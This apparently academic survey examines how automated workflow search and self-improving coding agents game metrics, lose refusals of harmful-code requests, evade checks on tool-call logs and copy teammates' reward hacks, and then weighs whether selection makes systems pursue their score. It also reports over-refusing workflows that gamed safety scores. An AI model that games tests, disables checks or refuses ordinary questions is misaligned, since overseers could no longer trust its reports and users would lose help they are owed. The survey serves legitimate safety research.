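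Reports from other searches suggest that gaming is a practical nuisance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes people's experiences with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. In one search, the program created a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant. Another user remarked that when a search seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. The AFlow design that Zhou and colleagues excluded from their robot experiments is another case.

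### Properties that the metric leaves out

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the term "misevolution" for unintended, harmful changes in self-improving agents. They ran the workflow search method AFlow for 20 iterations on HumanEval's programming problems, starting from a single call to Qwen2.5-72B. They then tested the initial and best workflows on RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of requests for harmful code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent.

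The winning workflow, which looked harmless, generated three solutions independently and had the model choose one. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step could favor a more detailed but more dangerous solution. In one case, the model passed over a program that only printed a simulation and picked one that communicated with an attacker's server.

The drop in refusals is about what this structure would produce by itself. If each of the three calls independently refuses 36.3 percent of the time, and the final step picks any solution over a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three calls do, or $0.363^3 = 4.8$ percent of the time. Real refusals are probably correlated, because some requests are more obviously harmful than others, so this can't be the whole explanation. The search could therefore have lowered refusals without selecting against them, just by selecting an ensemble,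 as these searches often do. A hand-written ensemble would probably have the same weakness.

Memory had a similar effect. SE-Agent is a coding agent that summarizes strategies from its past work and consults them later. With Qwen3-Coder-480B as its model, it refused 99.4% of the RedCode-Gen requests at first, but only 54.4% after three rounds of work on SWE-bench, even though the model's weights had not changed. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

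The study's results on tools are weaker evidence of harmful change because the test had no earlier version of the agents for comparison. Agents built on eight models created or used tools unsafely in 65.5 percent of trials on average.

A property that the metric leaves out can also improve. Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, ran an evolutionary search for workflows with high task scores and then measured their safety. The safety test consists of harmful questions combined with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model past its safety training. The table compares the safety scores of the best hand-designed workflow for each task with those of the workflows that two searches found without considering safety:

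| Task | Hand-designed | AgentBreeder, task score only | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 31.2 | 39.4 | 57.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 17.8 | 58.0 | 76.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.6 | 43.8 | 61.0 |

Rosser and Foerster conclude that ignoring safety does not strongly push a search toward safe or unsafe behavior. However, the three hand-designed workflows differed in safety by 38 points with the same model, GPT-4o mini. A workflow's structure can evidently change its safety a great deal, and a search that scores only the task does not control whether safety improves or worsens. Some of the improvements may depend on the jailbreaks used, since a workflow that first restates the question could remove the text that makes the attack work.

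### Putting safety into the score

One remedy is to include safety in the score. AgentBreeder groups similar workflows and, within each group, discards any workflow that another matches or beats on both task score and safety and beats on at least one. In each of 20 generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten new workflows by changing one of the remaining workflows or combining two. Another model judged the answers to harmful questions against a list of principles. Rosser and Foerster also measured helpfulness on ordinary questions to catch workflows that refused everything.

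| Search and selected workflow | Task score | Best hand-designed task score | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, safest | 62.0 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU, safest | 84.0 | 81.6 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA, safest | 31.2 | 32.4 | 95.2 | 49.6 |
| GPQA, best balance of all three | 36.8 | 32.4 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The hand-designed workflows scored at most 40.8 on safety and between 85.2 and 87.2 on helpfulness. The safest GPQA workflow gamed the safety score and lost more than 35 points of helpfulness. Rosser and Foerster found that some workflows apologized and declined any question outside their field.

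After excluding gamed workflows, the paper reports an average safety gain of 79.4 percent over the best safety score of any hand-designed workflow. The gains were 111 percent on DROP, 107 percent on MMLU and only 21 percent on GPQA. The paper also reports that capability stayed the same or improved. This is true of the selected MMLU and GPQA workflows, but the DROP workflow scored 16 points below the best hand-designed one. The MMLU workflow also lost about 10 points of helpfulness, so some of its safety may come from unnecessary refusals.

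Newer methods try to stop a search from sacrificing one goal for another. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) rejects apparent safety gains that come from completing fewer tasks. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, search for coding agents whose programs both work and resist attacks. Their search keeps a separate best agent for each of several weightings of the two goals, and ranks agents by their largest weighted shortfall:

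$$g(H) = \max_j \lambda_j\,\big|z_j - f_j(H)\big|.$$

Here $f_j(H)$ is agent $H$'s score on goal $j$, $z_j$ is the best score on that goal so far, and $\lambda_j$ is the goal's weight. The formula gives the agent's largest weighted shortfall from the best scores, so lower values are better. Suppose the two goals are functionality and security, each with a best score of 80 and a weight of 0.5. An agent that scores 80 for functionality and 40 for security has a higher average than one that scores 58 for both. But its largest weighted shortfall is 20, compared with 11 for the balanced agent, so the balanced agent ranks higher.

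Security improved only marginally when the search optimized for functionality alone. The full method beat other searches by more than 10 percent on two secure-coding benchmarks. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues attribute this to several features working together, not just the ranking rule.

Adding objectives helps only with harms that someone has thought to measure. Each added score can also be gamed, as the refusals in AgentBreeder show.

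### Hidden tests and outdated tests

A search can also evaluate candidates on tests hidden from them. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent. The agent improves programs using a public score, and the search keeps a rewrite of the agent only if those programs do better on private data. A trick that raises only the public score therefore gives the agent no advantage.

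In an eight-day run, the search tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Srikanth and colleagues then measured gaming on a kind of task the search had not used, speeding up low-level programs that run on AI chips. The gaming rate fell from 55 percent for the first agent to 32 percent after the search. An agent that engineers had developed over two years had a rate of 39 percent.

Gaming can therefore decline during a search that selects for a score, at least when that score is private, though a rate of 32 percent is still high. The result doesn't establish that the private score caused the decline. Comparing this search with an otherwise identical one that selected on the public score could test that.

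Hiding the tests makes it harder for the meta agent to understand failures. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for meta agents, therefore lets the meta agent read the expected answers but removes them from the candidates' runs. The meta agent could still write what it has learned into a candidate's code. o1 posed the same risk when it read SWE-bench's private tests for the DGM. Candidates with web access could also look up the answers. *Evo-Bench* leaves access on because some tasks require web searches, and it scans the retrieved text for known signs of benchmark answers, but this check can miss unfamiliar sources.

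Even a good test can go out of date. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models tried to make permission-checking programs more efficient. One shortcut, which passed all the initial tests, was to remember a permission and check it again only when the user's access token changed. The experimenters then introduced permissions that depended on another person's and could end without the token changing. Programs with the shortcut kept acting after they had lost permission.

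Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran 48 searches using components from the DGM and a similar system. In 22 of them, an unsafe program stayed in first place under the old scores until the end of the search, even though the archive contained a correct one. Retesting the archive under the new rules led to the choice of a program that was correct according to the main tests in all 48 searches. Six of the chosen programs still behaved unsafely under new combinations of events.

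A search that detects a failure also needs a safe program to fall back on. When the current program and all its proposed replacements failed the tests, the usual rule kept the unsafe current program. Returning to the original program instead restored safety in each of 14 such cases. This works only while the original is still correct, so it needs retesting too.

### Readable code and human review

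Workflows consist of text and code, so people can inspect them much more easily than a model's weights. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), the paper that introduced SICA, treats this as a key safeguard, but treats observation alone as inadequate for systems that also update their weights.

Reading the code exposed the gaming in the tool-call experiment, because the DGM's archive records every edit and the agent's last edit showed how it had obtained its score. This method is less useful for AFlow's unsafe workflow, since nothing in an ensemble of three solutions looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues noticed the loss of refusals only by running a safety test. Even after they found the responsible step, which chooses among the solutions, adding a safety instruction to it raised the refusal rate only from 5.6 to 13.1 percent.

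People can also watch a search and intervene. A critique agent checked AlphaEvolve users' experiments beforehand for common loopholes, but gaming still occurred often. Users made progress by running an exploratory search, seeing what went wrong, and restarting with a better objective. This takes a lot of effort and depends on a person recognizing when a high score is not real progress.

An agent that can edit its own program might remove the safety restrictions in it. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) therefore keeps all safeguards in parts that the agent can't change and recommends reviewing the evolved code before use.

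Language models can take over some of the review. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, a second agent reads each candidate that passes evaluation and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Candidates that fail this inspection can't become parents.

### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides evidence on AI reviewers, although it studies how cheating spreads between agents rather than workflow search. Its 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were forbidden to write code for specific test inputs and told to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

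Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The result depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though nearly all the cheats were labeled "rejected". In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before a cheat was accepted. Among warned agents, 20 percent cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82 percent when it marked the cheat as accepted.

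Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. The archive of a workflow search could spread cheating in a similar way. In Meta Agent Search, for example, a gamed design would look to the meta agent like a success to build on. Vaid's agents were solving programming problems, not designing workflows, so a meta agent may respond differently. If it responds the same way, barring a gamed candidate from becoming a parent would not be enough as long as the meta agent could still read its code. Deleting the candidate from the archive might work better, but Vaid leaves open whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared record stops the spread.

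## Whether being selected for a score gives a system that score as its goal

An agent that cheats on a test appears to want to pass it. If a search keeps whatever raises a score, it may seem natural to expect workflows that seek the score, even in situations the search never covered. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, describe a related worry, that several simple AI systems might accidentally form one larger agent with goals that none of them has. For workflow search, the argument has four premises:

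1. The search scores the workflow as a whole, not its members.
2. Parts survive because they raise that score.
3. Enough selection of this kind produces a system that itself pursues the score, or something close to it, in new situations.
4. This can happen even if no member seeks the score.

### Scores for the whole and survival of the parts

Nearly all the methods score only the whole workflow. GPTSwarm gives every edge in a sampled graph the same score, and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) counts solved tasks, whichever tool or step solved them. According to *Maestro* (2025), most reinforcement learning for teams of language models also rewards only the team's result, which doesn't show what each agent contributed.

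Methods that revise prompts locally are partial exceptions. GPTSwarm's node optimization uses the node's own record and a short description of its job, and MaAS has a language model review each operator. The revised prompt comes to fit the reviewer's idea of the job, which may or may not raise the total score. In MaAS, these revisions contributed more to accuracy than any other component tested.

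A part's survival depends only loosely on its effect on the score. Useless nodes kept much of their influence in the swarms Chen and colleagues built, and Meta Agent Search never discards a design. The DGM keeps any agent that can still edit code, so it also selects for that ability. The argument can still hold despite these exceptions, as long as the surviving parts raise the score overall.

### Being optimized and optimizing

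The claim that selection gives a system the score as its goal is much more doubtful. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a designer or a search optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

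"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that do well on an objective it explicitly represents. If a search finds a system that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls the search the base optimizer and the system a mesa-optimizer. Other definitions exist, and Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that optimization is notoriously difficult to define and that this definition is very mechanistic.

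By this definition, some searched workflows are optimizers. The winning ARC agent, for example, writes several programs and ranks them by how many example pairs they solve, so it searches through outputs using an objective written in its code. But that objective is success on the examples, while the search scored agents on a test grid whose answer the agent never sees. A program that only stored the example grids would solve every example pair and still fail the test.

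The same gap exists in any workflow that answers new questions. Without an answer key, the workflow can only optimize a substitute it can compute, such as the number of tests passed or the agreement between several drafts.

Hubinger and colleagues express the general problem in two lines:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

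The search chooses a system $\theta$ by how well its behavior $\pi_\theta$ does on the search's objective, $O_{\text{base}}$. The system's own objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$, affects the choice only through that behavior. For example, if pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on, a system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light will behave identically, so a search that scores behavior gives them the same score. Even strong selection for a score can therefore produce a system with a different goal, and the difference may appear only in a new situation.

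### A test of behavior

Reading the code is less informative when most of the work happens inside a language model. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test based on behavior, defining an agent as a system that would change its behavior if its actions had different effects. A mouse that usually finds cheese on its right will start going left if someone moves the cheese to the left and the mouse can learn of the change. But a thermostat will keep switching on a heater in a cold room even after someone has rewired the heater to cool the air.

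For a workflow, the equivalent test is to change the metric after the search has ended. Suppose a workflow takes a majority vote over three independent attempts, each with a 65 percent chance of being right, and so answers 72 percent of questions correctly. Under a new rule, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and "I don't know" earns nothing. The workflow now loses about 0.13 points per question. It could instead gain at least about 0.15 points by answering only when all three attempts agree. A system with the score as its goal would make this change if it could learn the new rule and work out the better strategy.

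Passing this test isn't enough if the new rule appears in the prompt, because a system that only follows instructions would also adapt. It would be stronger evidence if a system kept pursuing its old score after the user asked for something else.

### Where the optimizing happens in three systems

The fixed vote fails the test because its code counts answers the same way however they score. The optimizing took place during the search, when the meta agent proposed designs and the program compared their scores on the benchmark. After the search, the vote only picks the most common answer.

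A theorem by Jørgensen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They treat agency as trivial if a system's policy never changes with its circumstances, because any policy maximizes a constant utility. They prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if each member's policy stays the same whatever changes elsewhere, provided the description of the group keeps all the information the group acts on. Frozen models with fixed prompts in a fixed program appear to meet this condition.

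MaAS weighs accuracy against cost only during training. The controller that Zhang, Niu and colleagues trained assembles a different workflow for each question, which makes MaAS look more like a system with a goal, but it picks operators without comparing the expected results of different workflows. Like the thermostat, it doesn't respond to changes in the consequences of its actions. If debate became ten times as expensive, the controller would choose it as often as before until someone retrained it.

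Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. A trained policy is generally not an agent by their definition, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They add that assessing whether a system is goal-directed often means examining the process that created it as well. If the search counts as part of the system, then the system does have the score as its goal, but this is unsurprising because people built the search to pursue the score.

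A self-editing agent that sees its own scores comes closest to pursuing them. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), the best version so far sees the results of earlier versions when it writes the next one. The meta agent in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' hyperagents receives the location of earlier results and the number of iterations remaining. If the benchmark changed, later versions would probably adapt, because the agent that writes them would read the new results. Part of the optimization therefore happens inside the system.

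However, selection did not create this aim, since the first hyperagent already had access to its scores and an instruction to modify its code before any selection. Hubinger and colleagues call a system whose assigned task is optimization a meta-optimizer, whereas in mesa-optimization a system optimizes because doing so helps with some other task. The agents also don't control which versions survive. According to *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, SICA uses the score only to choose which version makes the next edit and which version to build on, since no weights change.

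SICA's scoring rule offers a way to tell an agent that pursues the score from one that simply tries to solve the task. Apart from a penalty for running out of time, the score is

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{c}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{t}{300\text{ s}}\right)\right),$$

where $p$ is the benchmark result from 0 to 1, $c$ is the cost per problem and $t$ is the time. The first version spent an average of $1.91 and 130 seconds per problem. At that rate, a failed attempt earns about 0.34 and a success 0.84, while giving up immediately earns almost 0.5. An agent that pursued $U$ would therefore abandon any problem that it had less than a 31 percent chance of solving. That would include many SWE-bench problems for the first version, which solved only 17 percent of them.

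The results show no sign of agents giving up strategically. After 15 iterations, SICA solved 51 percent of the SWE-bench problems, and its average time per problem across all its benchmarks had fallen only to about 115 seconds. One would expect this from agents that follow their instructions to solve problems, but 15 iterations may also have been too few for the search to find an agent that gives up strategically.

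The DGM agent that got around the check for invented tool calls is harder to classify. The check relied on special markers in the log, and the agent's last edit replaced them with a different format, despite instructions not to change them. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agent, and a comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch to a structured format. The agent may have been trying to defeat the check, or it may have been tidying the log and defeated the check by accident. The edit would have received a perfect score either way, so gaming alone is weak evidence that a system seeks its score.

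### Goals that no member has

A group can pursue a goal that none of its members pursues. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. The critic learns to predict the reward for each action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither maximizes the reward itself, but the researchers prove that, in a simple one-step case, one can accurately describe the pair as a single agent that does.

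This works because the critic keeps learning. If the reward changes, the critic's predictions change, and so do the actor's choices. During a workflow search, the program that records scores plays a similar role to the critic, but a fixed workflow has no similar part after the search ends.

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the result by treating each country as a single agent. With median voting, the error was 89 percent lower than if they had assumed pollution would stay the same. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9 percent higher. How a group combines its members' choices can therefore affect whether it acts like one agent. But these citizens cared about the outcome and adapted to one another, whereas the three attempts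 in a voting workflow receive no information about the score.

Good coordination is not evidence of a shared goal. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) measures synergy in groups of language models without attributing human-like thinking to them. It treats synergy as a property of how the parts relate to the whole. High synergy could show that agents work as a unit, but not what the unit is trying to achieve.

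### What longer searches, memory and training could change

Much of this case against the argument depends on the limits of current methods. The searches select weakly, most of the workflows keep nothing from one task to the next, and the models are frozen. Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to expect more learned optimizers if such limits disappear. In their simplified model, a search can spend its optimization power on tuning fixed rules or on finding a system that optimizes for itself. It chooses

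$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x,$$

where $P$ is the search's total optimization power in bits and $N$ is the number of situations that each need a different policy. The system applies $x$ bits of its own in each situation, and finding a system that can do this costs the search $f(x)$ bits.

Suppose a search can supply $P = 100$ bits of optimization, and producing a system that applies $x$ bits itself uses $f(x) = 10x$ of them. If the system faces two situations, fixed rules are best and provide 50 bits for each. If it faces twenty, fixed rules provide only 5 bits each, while a system that optimizes for itself can apply 10. More varied tasks therefore favor systems that do their own optimizing. A frozen language model may strengthen this effect by making $f(x)$ small, because it can already plan. The search may only need to add an instruction to list several approaches and compare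 them. A fairly short search could then produce a workflow that optimizes as it runs, although its objective would not have to be the score.

Hubinger and colleagues also expect saved information to make learned optimization easier. In 2019 they called networks that keep information between episodes completely hypothetical. Hyperagents have since written themselves a memory that lasts across generations. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes AHE, a system that pairs each edit with a prediction it can check against the outcome. An agent that can predict how an edit will change its score has much of the ability needed to pursue that score.

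Training the weights would remove a more important limit, because selection could then change how a model tends to behave, even on prompts the search never used. *SIA* (2026) describes a self-improving system that updates both a model's weights and the program around it. One of its agents reads the full record of each run as well as the scores. Training every member of a team on the team's reward could also give each member tendencies that it would keep outside the team. The button and lamp problem would still remain, because a trained system might pursue something that only coincided with the score during training.

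A frozen model may also pursue a metric because its prompt describes one. Meta Agent Search, for example, prompts its meta agent to maximize the score. A search can also add such a description itself, as GEPA did in Yang and Li's tests when it wrote rules from the grader's scoring scheme into GPT-6's prompt. This is probably the most likely way for a current workflow to come to pursue something close to its score, and selection contributes by keeping the prompt that contains the rules. But the aim is easy to find and remove because it is written in plain text.

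An experiment could test whether selection adds anything beyond such instructions. The survey describes another system, RQGM, in which the evaluator can change between stages of a search. After such a change, researchers could give the first agent and a heavily selected one the same request, one that conflicts with the old score. If the selected agent favored the old score more often, the cause would have to be its code, prompts or memory, since both agents would use the same frozen model.
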